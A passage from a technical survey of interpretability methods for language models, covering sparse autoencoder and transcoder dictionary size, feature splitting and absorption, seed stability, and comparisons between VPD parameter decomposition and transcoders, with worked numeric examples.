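Ameisen and colleagues suggest replacing a CLT's separate decoders with linear maps that all features share. Each feature would have one decoder vector, and one matrix per pair of layers would convert that vector for use at the later layer. For Llama 3.2 1B, this would need 120 matrices of about 4.2 million entries each, or 0.5 billion in total. The CLT would then have 4.8 billion parameters instead of 20.4 billion. The design assumes that all features change direction in the same way between two layers, which might not be true.

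Limiting how many layers ahead each feature can write would save fewer parameters, though it would also require weaker assumptions. If each feature wrote only to its own layer and the next three, the Llama CLT would have 58 decoders instead of 136, and 9.9 billion parameters in total.

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using VPD to decompose a model only on text relevant to a particular question. This might take much less compute, but it would miss the subcomponents that matter elsewhere. guydar's post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* suggests starting a transcoder or parameter decomposition from copies of the model's own neurons, with some random noise to make the copies differ. It cites an earlier experiment in which starting an SAE's features from samples of its training data sped up training by about 10%. Starting from the neurons might speed it up more, but it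 could also bias the result towards the neurons, which already account for most of the activations in some transcoders.

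## Dictionary size and feature splitting

Researchers choose the size of a sparse dictionary before they train it, so the number of features in an SAE, transcoder or CLT does not measure how many features the model has. The choice affects what each feature means, which links appear between layers, and how accurate the reconstruction is.

### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary can lower the reconstruction error without raising L0, because it has more features to choose from on each token. Some of the additional features are rarely active. In training, a feature's benefit is roughly the squared error it removes when active multiplied by how often it is active. A feature that removes a squared error of 4 on 1% of tokens lowers the average by 0.04. One that removes a squared error of 100 on one token in 100,000 lowers it by only 0.001, so a small dictionary will leave it out.

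In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model. They fitted the unexplained share of the variance with a formula that depends on the number of features $n$ and the number of active features $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor that no number of features removes. With 50 active features, the formula gives these values:

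| Features | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.289 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| 131,072 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.390 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.327 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.082 | 0.192 | 0.274 |

The exponent of $n$ is about −0.18 in this case, so each doubling of the dictionary removes 12% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 46 times as many features. The error falls faster when more features are active. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found exponents of similar size, from 0.12 to 0.18, for vectors that summarise whole texts.

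Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. They had not expected the error to have a floor, and suggested that activations may contain unstructured noise that sparse features cannot capture.

#### Different laws at different layers

A law fitted at one layer of GPT-4 is a poor guide to a dictionary that covers every layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate law at each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. The benefit of extra width was high at the first layers, low in the middle, and highest about five-sixths of the way through, where the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's.

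They attribute the differences to the shape of the activations at each layer. Suppose a model represents the time of year as a point on a circle, and only one feature may be active at a time. With eight evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed points are 22.5 degrees from the nearest direction, which leaves 15% of their squared length unexplained. Sixteen directions reduce this to 4%. Each feature then covers a shorter part of the year, but no number of directions divides the circle into natural units. If the activations vary along $d$ dimensions instead of one, halving the spacing takes about $2^d$ times as many features.

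In the Gemma models, curvature was the best single predictor of the exponent, and it predicted the exponent at layers left out of the fit better than any smooth function of depth. To separate the effect of curvature from that of the number of ways activations vary, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial data sets. The number of ways the data varied mainly determined how fast the error fell. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest dictionaries, and the SAEs reconstructed flat data almost perfectly.

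The evidence from Gemma is less complete. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, some widths were trained longer, which could affect the exponents, and only six layers had enough widths to estimate a floor. Still, giving every layer the same number of features does not give them all the same level of detail. A link between two layers may therefore join a broad feature to a narrow one because the layers are at different depths.

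### How features split and absorb one another

In feature splitting, several narrower features replace one broad feature as the dictionary grows. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

Splitting can reduce the error without adding active features. Suppose commas produce the activation (1, 0.2) and full stops produce (1, −0.2). A single punctuation feature that writes (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 on each. Adding a second feature for the remainder removes the error but raises L0 from 1 to 2. Replacing the single feature with two narrow ones, one for each mark, also removes the error but keeps L0 at 1. Some of the gain from a larger dictionary therefore comes from splitting concepts that a smaller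 one already covered.

Feature absorption leaves the general feature in the dictionary, but with gaps where a more specific feature takes over its contribution. Take a model in which an ordinary open bracket produces the activation (1, 0) and an open bracket in code produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can both reconstruct these activations exactly:

| Dictionary | Ordinary bracket | Bracket in code | Total active on 7 ordinary and 3 code brackets |
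|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | "Open bracket" | "Open bracket" and "in code" | 13 |
| Merged | "Open bracket" | "Open bracket in code" | 10 |

In the separate dictionary, a code bracket needs two active features. The merged dictionary needs only one, with direction (0.71, 0.71) and strength 1.41, so any loss that counts active features is lower for the merged dictionary. An L1 penalty is also lower, because the total strength is 11.2 instead of 13. Under TopK with $K = 1$, only the merged dictionary can reconstruct both kinds of bracket.

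The general feature can develop this gap just by changing the direction it reads. If it reads (1, −1), it gives 1 on an ordinary bracket and 0 on a bracket in code. Chanin and colleagues derived the same result for any pair of features in which the specific one is active only when the general one is. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that average absorption rates reached about 0.35 in tests of many dictionaries and rose with both width and sparsity.

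*Tree SAE* (2026) describes the test that produces these rates, which uses the first letters of words. A linear classifier finds a direction for each letter, and a second classifier selects the features that best detect the letter. The absorption rate counts cases in which those features miss the letter. To measure splitting, the test checks whether adding another feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Both measures assume that the letter is one of the model's own units, which nobody has established.

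Written descriptions can hide these changes. Gao and colleagues cite a case from Bills and colleagues (2023), who found a feature that responded to "stop" only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" still scored highly because the scoring method gave too much weight to finding the feature's activations and too little to avoiding false alarms. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as larger dictionaries produce narrower features.

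### What happens to the links

Absorption changes which feature an effect is attributed to. In the bracket example, suppose a later feature, "closing bracket due", reads (0.9, 0). On code, with the separate dictionary, it receives a contribution of 0.9 from "open bracket" and 0 from "in code". With the merged dictionary, it receives 1.41 × 0.71 × 0.9 = 0.9 from "open bracket in code". The model and the total are the same, but the first graph shows code as irrelevant to closing the bracket, while the second shows a code feature as the only cause. With the merged dictionary, removing "open bracket" would have no effect on code prompts, which could wrongly suggest that the model closes brackets in code by a different mechanism.

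Splitting instead increases the number of links. If "closing bracket due" splits into four features for citations, code, dates and asides, all four may read nearly the same direction. "Open bracket" then links to four features instead of one, with about a quarter of its total link weight going to each. If "open bracket" splits into the same four contexts, there are 16 strong links between the two layers, but only four join features that are active together. This would help explain why large CLTs have many strong links between features that never activate on the same token.

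After a feature splits, the graph for a single prompt may still contain just one link. But the graphs for a citation and a line of code will have different nodes, so it is harder to see that the two share a mechanism. Researchers can group the nodes by hand if they recognise them as parts of the same feature.

Splitting also makes one-to-one matching between dictionaries less reliable. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting as several child features that write the parent's direction, each on a separate part of the inputs. The children's average squared strengths add up to the parent's. If three children have 50%, 30% and 20% of the total, the parent's best one-to-one match accounts for only half of its activity, even though the two dictionaries describe exactly the same thing.

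### Is any dictionary size the natural one?

If SAEs found a model's basic units, a large enough dictionary should contain all of them, and making it larger should add nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested this idea in two ways.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improve the smaller SAE when added, so they contain information it had missed. Others only work as replacements for similar features already there. An earlier version of the paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), used these additions and swaps to move gradually from one size to another, and the reconstruction error fell at each step. The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and there was no obvious size at which to stop.

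The second method tests whether features in a larger SAE can be broken down further. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, so it describes each feature as a sparse combination of other features. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Such combinations form because the sparsity loss penalizes active features, and a single Einstein feature can replace the three general ones.

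Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain compound features, so researchers should choose a size that suits their task. A meta-SAE doesn't establish what the basic units are, because someone also had to choose its dictionary size and sparsity level. The Einstein result shows that a feature can be divided, but the model might still use it as a whole.

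### Different seeds, different features

Splitting may be one reason SAEs of the same size learn different features from different random seeds. When child features all write the same direction, many ways of dividing the inputs among them give the same error and the same L0, so the loss does not determine which division training will reach.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) measures agreement between runs in several ways. A loose measure finds each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other run, then averages these values. A strict measure matches features one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. It counts a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same feature and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

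Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the strict measure to test whether more training data makes features reproducible. They compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Training activations | Both matchings agree | Shared under the strict test |
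|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

SAEs trained on less data often preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the references did, so good reconstruction didn't show that the features had stabilized. Agreement between the two matchings wasn't much more reliable as evidence. In one matched pair with cosines around 0.5, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical words, while the reference feature responded to mathematical expressions and code. In another pair, with cosines above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives. More data didn't steadily reduce absorption, and some of the smaller runs had less absorption than the reference.

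The experiment was probably easier than a test across seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. It is also unclear from the paper whether the smaller runs took fewer training steps, so the improvement may come partly from longer training.

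Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that don't recur often lie in a subspace that does, so they are not necessarily noise. For example, one run might find three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and another might find the same three rotated by 60 degrees. No direction in the first run then has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, but both sets span the same plane. Ghosh and colleagues describe the unstable features as contributing little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. A researcher could therefore ignore many of them with little loss, but should be cautious about any explanation that depends on one.

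Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature found by one SAE from an image model (DINOv2 or SigLIP), then separately removed its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. The second change reproduced the first, within a squared error of 25%, for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair met this threshold in controls with random directions or shuffled matches.

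Two features can write the same direction but be active on different parts of an image. Let $c$ be the cosine between the directions they write, $\rho$ the cosine between their activation strengths over all tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the overall sizes of those strengths. At the layer where the features are removed, the relative error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With $r = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the error is 0.29, so the pair fails at that layer even though its directions are nearly identical. In each setting, this calculation correctly predicted the result at the model's output for at least 98.7% of pairs. It would take little compute to run as a check before treating a node in one attribution graph as the same node in another.

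### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of nested dictionaries trained together. The smallest contains only the first group of features, the next adds a second group, and so on. Each dictionary reconstructs the activation using only its own features, and the loss sums their errors. Ghosh and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,384 features that contains smaller ones of 512, 1,536, 3,584 and 7,680.

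This makes absorption less likely to lower the loss. Suppose "open bracket" is in the first group and the features for code are in the second. In the earlier example, the full dictionary reconstructs all ten brackets exactly, with or without absorption, but the first group must also reconstruct them without the second. If "open bracket" activates on code, the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with an error of 1. If it doesn't activate, the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 3 to the first group's error over the three code brackets and uses three fewer active features. It lowers the loss only if the penalty for each active feature is greater than 1.

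Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the design in 2025. They reported less absorption on Gemma 2 2B but slightly worse reconstruction. The worse reconstruction is unsurprising, because the first features have to work both alone and as part of the full dictionary.

An ordinary SAE doesn't provide a good small dictionary in the same way. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reordered the features of TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 features and measured the error when using only the first part of each. In the fitted formula, the same number of features gives a higher error when they come from a larger dictionary. Splitting would produce this result, since each feature in the larger dictionary covers less.

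Nesting cannot prevent absorption between two features in the same group, because every nested dictionary contains both or neither. In the version above, the last group has 8,704 features, more than half the total. Researchers also choose the group sizes, which partly determine the levels of detail.

*C²R* (2026) tries to reduce splitting and absorption with a penalty instead of nesting. It relies on Minkowski's inequality, which implies that dividing one feature's activations among several features cannot lower the sum of their norms. For example, a feature with strength 1 on four tokens has a norm of 2. If two features cover two tokens each, their norms are about 1.41 each and 2.83 in total, so a penalty on the total discourages the split.

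### Does parameter decomposition avoid splitting?

Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD does not suffer from feature splitting. To test this, they decomposed their 67-million-parameter language model with four dictionary sizes, ranging from about 19,500 to 156,000 subcomponents (half to four times the 38,912 in the main run). The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. Per-layer transcoders and CLTs, by contrast, used nearly all their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

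The test counts a subcomponent as in use if it activates at least once per million tokens. The figure of 9,972 for the main run instead counts subcomponents with an average importance above one millionth, so the two numbers don't conflict.

#### Why removing parts in any combination helps

Suppose a weight matrix contains one mechanism that adds 1 to the score of a closing bracket whenever a bracket is open. A decomposition could split it into a part for prose and a part for code, each adding 1 on any open bracket. Because the parts must sum to the original weights, a third part has to subtract 1. If the decomposition marks only the prose part as important when the text is prose, removing the other two together gives the right score. But removing only the code part gives 0, and removing only the subtracting part gives 2. VPD's reconstruction losses penalise both errors, so this split has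 no advantage.

The rule still allows some splits. In the earlier example, ordinary brackets produce (1, 0) and brackets in code produce (1, 1). A subcomponent that reads (1, 0) could be split into one that reads (1, −1) and one that reads (0, 1). Their readings are 1 and 0 on ordinary brackets, and 0 and 1 on brackets in code. The parts add up to the original, and removing the one with a reading of 0 is always harmless. VPD's frequency loss would favour this split, because each part is important on fewer tokens.

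The split stops working if code without a bracket produces (0, 1). The readings are then −1 and 1, so the two parts cancel and VPD has to mark both as important, although the original subcomponent would not be active. Such splits therefore work only if the activations cleanly separate the contexts, a much stronger requirement than transcoders have.

#### The geometric check

Bushnaq and colleagues examined whether the extra transcoder features are new or are fragments of old ones, which can't be determined from the number of features in use. They compared the write directions of features in small and large dictionaries, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the 4,000-feature per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the 32,000-feature version. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest. The pattern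 was similar for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

The first figure is good evidence that transcoder features split, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to contain a second match by chance. The VPD figure is harder to interpret because a subcomponent with no match also counts as not having split, and VPD's subcomponents generally had low cosines across runs of different sizes.

Runs with different seeds show the same problem. By the loose measure, the average highest cosine was 0.48 for the directions that VPD subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. With their usual training losses, per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and CLTs 0.61. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the model's final predictions, as VPD does, the figures fell to 0.44 and 0.35. They suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, and they consider faithfulness to the original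 computation more important than agreement between seeds.

#### What the flat count means

The flat count shows that VPD doesn't fill extra capacity simply because it is available. The 7,000 or so subcomponents still may not be the model's true parts, since another run could find a similar number of different ones. The flat count also doesn't rule out splits already present in the smallest run, which had far more subcomponents available than it used.

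A less favourable possibility is that some of VPD's unused subcomponents stopped working during training and never recovered, like the dead features of large SAEs. To help distinguish these explanations, one could start a run from a deliberately split decomposition and check whether training merges the pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed, including a small model trained on simple stories and toy models with known mechanisms. The toy models are the best evidence that the count can be correct as well as stable. Nobody has repeated the test on a large language model, which is likely to have many more mechanisms and where searches for harmful combinations may be less effective.

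### The case for splitting

Splitting isn't always a defect. If a model's activations differ between commas and full stops, a dictionary that separates them describes the model more accurately than one that doesn't. Dictionaries of increasing size could then describe the model in increasing detail, like maps at different scales. *Tree SAE* takes this view and has the SAE learn the hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where a broad feature's active region is approximately the union of the barely overlapping regions of several narrower features, which is also how a category relates to its members.

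*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a dictionary can differ from the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. If a network has learned "open bracket in code" as a single unit, a dictionary that merges it into one feature is the right one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the general category of punctuation may be what affects the model's behaviour, and a fully split dictionary has no feature for that category.

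Splitting a feature matters for tracing a computation when later layers treat the narrower features differently. If commas are at (1, 0.2) and full stops are at (1, −0.2), a later feature that reads (1, 0) responds equally to both, so the split adds nothing to an explanation of that feature. A later feature that reads (0, 1) responds to commas and is suppressed by full stops, so an explanation with a single punctuation feature would miss the cause. The right level of detail can therefore differ between two links from the same feature. Researchers can test whether a link needs the split by replacing one narrower feature's contribution with another's and checking whether the later feature or the model's prediction changes.

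Absorption is harder to defend, even where the hierarchy is real. A feature labelled "open bracket" that does not activate on three out of ten open brackets is a poor detector of them, and a reader can't tell from the label that it misses any.

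## Transcoders and weight components compared on the same model

The number of VPD subcomponents is stable, but that doesn't show whether they describe a network better than transcoder features do. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two on their 67-million-parameter language model. They replaced all four of its MLPs at once with per-layer transcoders, CLTs or VPD subcomponents, and measured how much each replacement raised the model's cross-entropy. The transcoders and CLTs used BatchTopK, with dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 features.

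### Three measures of sparsity

Any of these methods can lower its error by using more active parts, so a fair comparison needs equal sparsity. But the methods count different kinds of parts. A per-layer transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, while a CLT feature also writes to every later layer. A VPD subcomponent belongs to only one of an MLP's two weight matrices, so reproducing an MLP takes subcomponents from both.

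Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: the active parts per module, the active parts that help produce one MLP's output, and the weights in all the active parts. A module is one layer of a transcoder or one weight matrix. The table shows a case with 16 active parts per module. The residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, so a per-layer transcoder feature has 1,536 weights, a VPD subcomponent has 3,840, and a CLT feature has 2,688 on average.

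| Method | Per module | Per MLP output | Weights in active parts, four MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| CLT | 16 | 40 on average | 172,032 |
| VPD | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

When each method was trained with its usual loss, VPD raised cross-entropy less than the other two methods at a given sparsity, on all three measures. The third measure is the hardest for VPD because, in this example, its active parts contain five times as many weights as the transcoders' active parts.

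The test still favours VPD in several ways. VPD trains on the model's final predictions, which the test measures, while transcoders and CLTs usually train to match MLP outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison somewhat unfair. VPD also trained on 26 times as many tokens as the other methods. The network that selects VPD's subcomponents uses activations from every layer and from later tokens, whereas a transcoder selects its features using only one vector. Finally, none of the three counts includes the model's own neurons, which VPD keeps between its two sets of subcomponents but a transcoder replaces.

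### Clean inputs and accumulated errors

To remove the difference in training, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders and CLTs on the KL divergence between the original and modified models' predictions. To do this, they had to choose each transcoder's input.

With clean input, each transcoder receives the residual stream that the original model would have at that layer, so earlier transcoders' errors don't affect its input. With errors passed on, it receives the modified model's residual stream, which includes those errors. The third set-up replaces only one MLP at a time and runs the others as usual. If a transcoder computed exactly what its MLP computes, all three set-ups would give similar results.

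The table shows the rise in cross-entropy for per-layer transcoders when the test matched their training and when it didn't.

| Training set-up | Matching test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors passed on |
| Errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean input |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |

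VPD raised cross-entropy by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests, so it no longer did better than the transcoders in the test that matched their training. With 16 active features and clean input, for example, transcoders raised cross-entropy by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But changing the set-up made the transcoders' results 3 to 20 times worse, and CLTs showed the same pattern. For scale, a rise of 3 in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by about 20.

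A small example shows how passing errors on during training can cause this. Suppose the first MLP writes 1.0, and the second reads it and writes twice as much. The first transcoder is too sparse to be accurate and writes 0.8. The second transcoder can compensate by learning to multiply by 2.5, which gives the correct 2.0. But with clean input, it reads 1.0 and writes 2.5 instead of 2.0.

Training with clean input allows a different mistake. The two MLPs together add 3.0 to the residual stream. If the first transcoder writes 3.0 and the second writes nothing, the total is still right, and the second never reads the first one's output during training. Once errors are passed on, the second transcoder reads 3.0 instead of the 1.0 it read during training. In both cases, the transcoders have learned to produce the right result together without learning what each MLP does. A CLT that merges two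 steps of a computation has a similar fault.

VPD trains with random sets of weight matrices masked, so each matrix has to work with both intact and altered neighbours. Bushnaq and colleagues also credit its use of the original architecture, in which every reconstruction runs some portion of the model's own weights. VPD's method of selecting subcomponents may also help, because during training it calculates their importances from the original model's activations. If the tests did the same, errors in earlier layers could not affect which subcomponents VPD selects, although they do affect which features a transcoder selects.

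VPD was more stable, but when only one MLP was replaced, it did about twice as much damage as transcoders trained for that test. Oddly, replacing one MLP with VPD subcomponents did roughly as much damage as replacing four, while the damage from transcoders trained one layer at a time grew several times over. The VPD results are also hard to reconcile with another figure in the same paper. Keeping only the important subcomponents in all 24 matrices, including those for attention, raised cross-entropy by 0.23, so doing this in the MLPs alone should not have raised it by 0.32 or more. The description of the comparison doesn't explain the difference.

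The result is also weak evidence about most public transcoders, which are trained to match each MLP's output. This training does not reward a per-layer transcoder for correcting another layer's errors. Even training on the model's predictions does not necessarily make transcoders brittle. Hu and colleagues trained the transcoders for their reasoning model with a bridging loss designed to make original and replaced layers interchangeable, but the VPD comparison did not include this loss.

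### Intruder detection

Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test to compare how interpretable the features and subcomponents were. A language model received several passages that activated the same feature or subcomponent, plus one that didn't, and had to pick out the odd one. If a feature responds to closing brackets, for example, a passage without any is easy to spot. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

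VPD's score depended heavily on the importance cutoff above which a component counted as active. With a cutoff of 0, many of the examples were noise. Raising it to 0.1 greatly improved the scores and made VPD competitive with transcoders and CLTs trained on MLP outputs. VPD scored higher than transcoders and CLTs trained on the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the cutoff by arguing that subcomponents with importance below 0.1 contribute little. Removing them raised the model's cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. This is a reasonable argument for ignoring them, but a similar cutoff might also help other methods. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, found neurons easier to interpret when they counted only each neuron's strongest activations.

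No transcoder in the study matched VPD on both the intruder test and cross-entropy. Transcoders trained on MLP outputs were about as interpretable as VPD but reproduced the model's predictions less well. Training them on the predictions closed that gap but made them less interpretable. However, this evidence comes from one small model, and VPD's developers ran the tests.

### An outside test on larger models

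VPD did much worse in a test by another group. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared it with their own method and with a transcoder on one weight matrix from each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen 3 8B. Their transcoder predicts the output of one matrix instead of a whole MLP. They trained all the methods on 2 billion tokens, with an average of 32 active parts per token.

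The paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each subcomponent with one feature of a sparse autoencoder so that the two are always active together. The autoencoder and the subcomponents are trained jointly, with one loss for reconstructing the residual stream from the features and another for reproducing the matrix's output from the active subcomponents. Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't train its subcomponents to add up to the original weights or to withstand removal in any combination.

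The table shows the percentage of intruders that the judge identified. As in the VPD study, guessing would give 20%.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68 | 62 | 57 |
| Transcoder | 54 | 29 | 60 |
| VPD | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| VPD with a local loss | 43 | 25 | 24 |

VPD did no better than chance on Gemma and barely better on Qwen. Raising the cutoff to 0.1 did not fix this on either model. Its subcomponents in Gemma were also highly redundant. For a typical pair, the tokens that activated both made up 44% of the tokens that activated either, compared with 10% for the transcoder and 3% for ASPD.

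Cao and colleagues then tested edits to the weights. They chose a feature from a separate SAE, deleted the parts with the largest estimated effect on it, and measured how far the damage was confined to that feature. They divided the result by the score for deleting the same number of random parts. On the three models, the transcoder scored 3.0, 4.3 and 2.5, while VPD scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, no better than random deletion. The test assumes that SAE features are the right targets for an edit, which favors methods that learn from activations.

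They attribute VPD's poor results to its training signal, which passes back from the model's final output through all the later layers. The bottom row of the table shows the results of testing this explanation by adding a loss at the matrix itself. The added loss raised the scores by only 2 to 6 points, so distance from the output doesn't seem to be the main problem.

Poor tuning could also explain the results, because VPD needs new settings for each model and a badly chosen sparsity penalty can make a decomposition collapse. The main run by Bushnaq and colleagues used more than six times as many tokens and decomposed every layer together. Cao and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. The results are therefore weak evidence that VPD cannot work on larger models, but they suggest that getting it to work will be difficult.

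### Attention computations that span several heads

VPD's largest advantage over transcoders is in analysing attention. A transformer's attention layer has several heads, each with its own attention weights, and researchers usually analyse one head at a time. A head turns the current token's activation into a query and an earlier token's activation into a key, then takes their dot product to get a score. A softmax converts the scores into attention weights.

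VPD splits the matrices that produce queries and keys. Let $c$ be a query subcomponent and $k$ a key subcomponent. Leaving out a constant, the score that head $h$ gives to token $s$ when the model is processing token $t$ is

$$Z^{h}_{ts} = \sum_{c,k} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^{h} \cdot R_{t-s}\, u_k^{h}\big)\,(v_k \cdot x_s).$$

The first and last factors are the two subcomponents' readings, which are the same for every head. The middle factor depends on the head and on the distance between the tokens, which the model encodes with the rotation $R_{t-s}$. A score is therefore a sum of contributions from pairs of subcomponents, and the same pair can act in many heads.

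Suppose the query reading is 2 and the key reading is 1.5 on each of two earlier tokens. In one head, the middle factor is 1.0 for the previous token and 0.2 for a token five places back. The pair adds 3.0 to the previous token's score and 0.6 to the other token's score. If these were the only tokens and nothing else contributed, the head would give 92% of its attention to the previous token. Without the pair, it would divide its attention equally.

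#### Attention to the previous token

In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Several other heads in the layer also favour recent tokens, though less strongly.

VPD attributes this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, the pair that is important on nearly every token. In several heads, their middle factor is largest at short distances. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had favoured them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

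Bushnaq and colleagues also asked why the model would use several heads for the same thing. Each head can carry at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so several heads together can bring forward more information about the previous token. The directions that the heads read overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. They describe this as weak evidence that the heads carry different information.

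The removal test is much better evidence than the subcomponents' weights. Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have some weight in every head, but VPD's losses encourage this, because a subcomponent that serves five heads counts only once towards the sparsity penalty. VPD could therefore use one subcomponent for similar behaviours that the heads had learned independently.

#### Why a head attends to a token

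The same query subcomponent also pairs with a second key subcomponent, which is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text. Some heads attend most to a nearby boundary, and one attends to a boundary much further back.

Another query subcomponent activates strongly on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, because it can't affect attention without a matching key. The detector is rather crude, since it also connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This query-key pair acts mainly in one head, so VPD does not spread every computation across the layer.

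Unlike a CLT graph, a VPD graph can help explain why a head attended to a particular token. For example, one graph traces how the model predicts ">" after "< u , v", with a probability of 0.547. In the third layer, a query for closing delimiters matches a key for opening ones, and attention then carries information about "<" to the current position. MLP subcomponents in the last two layers use that information to promote ">". Removing two of these subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" to 0.046 and shifted the model's prediction towards other delimiters such as ")".

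These are a few hand-picked behaviours, mostly from one layer of a four-layer model. ASPD adds an example from GPT-2 Small. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 weight matrices into 442,368 subcomponents, then studied a known circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Deleting one query and one key subcomponent from an attention head suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Cao and colleagues had identified both subcomponents without any labels from earlier research on the circuit.

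### Scale, tools and edits

Activation methods have been applied to much larger models than VPD has, with public transcoders and graph-building tools for models of up to 27 billion parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues have released their code, but no one has used VPD to decompose a complete language model larger than 67 million parameters.

A model with edited subcomponents needs nothing extra to run, whereas researchers normally use transcoder features to intervene while the model is running. But the emoticon edit did worse than well-trained adapters, so ease of editing is not yet a strong practical reason to choose VPD.

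### Features of the data and parts of the computation

Goodfire, the company where several of VPD's developers work, argues for decomposing weights partly because reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them. A feature may show that the model has represented an open bracket, but not which operation in the weights produced that representation.

Bushnaq and colleagues add that a transcoder is a different network from the MLP it imitates. It is usually wider and can compute functions that the MLP cannot. Because it is trained to be accurate and sparse on a particular body of text, its features may reflect what tends to occur together in that text.

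Suppose a layer simply doubles every activation. A transcoder trained on program code would learn features for brackets and variable names, while one trained on poetry would learn different features, even though the layer's weights and operation are the same in both cases. A list of these features would suggest that the layer performs thousands of specialised steps. Researchers who used the list to predict what the layer does on a new kind of text could make serious errors.

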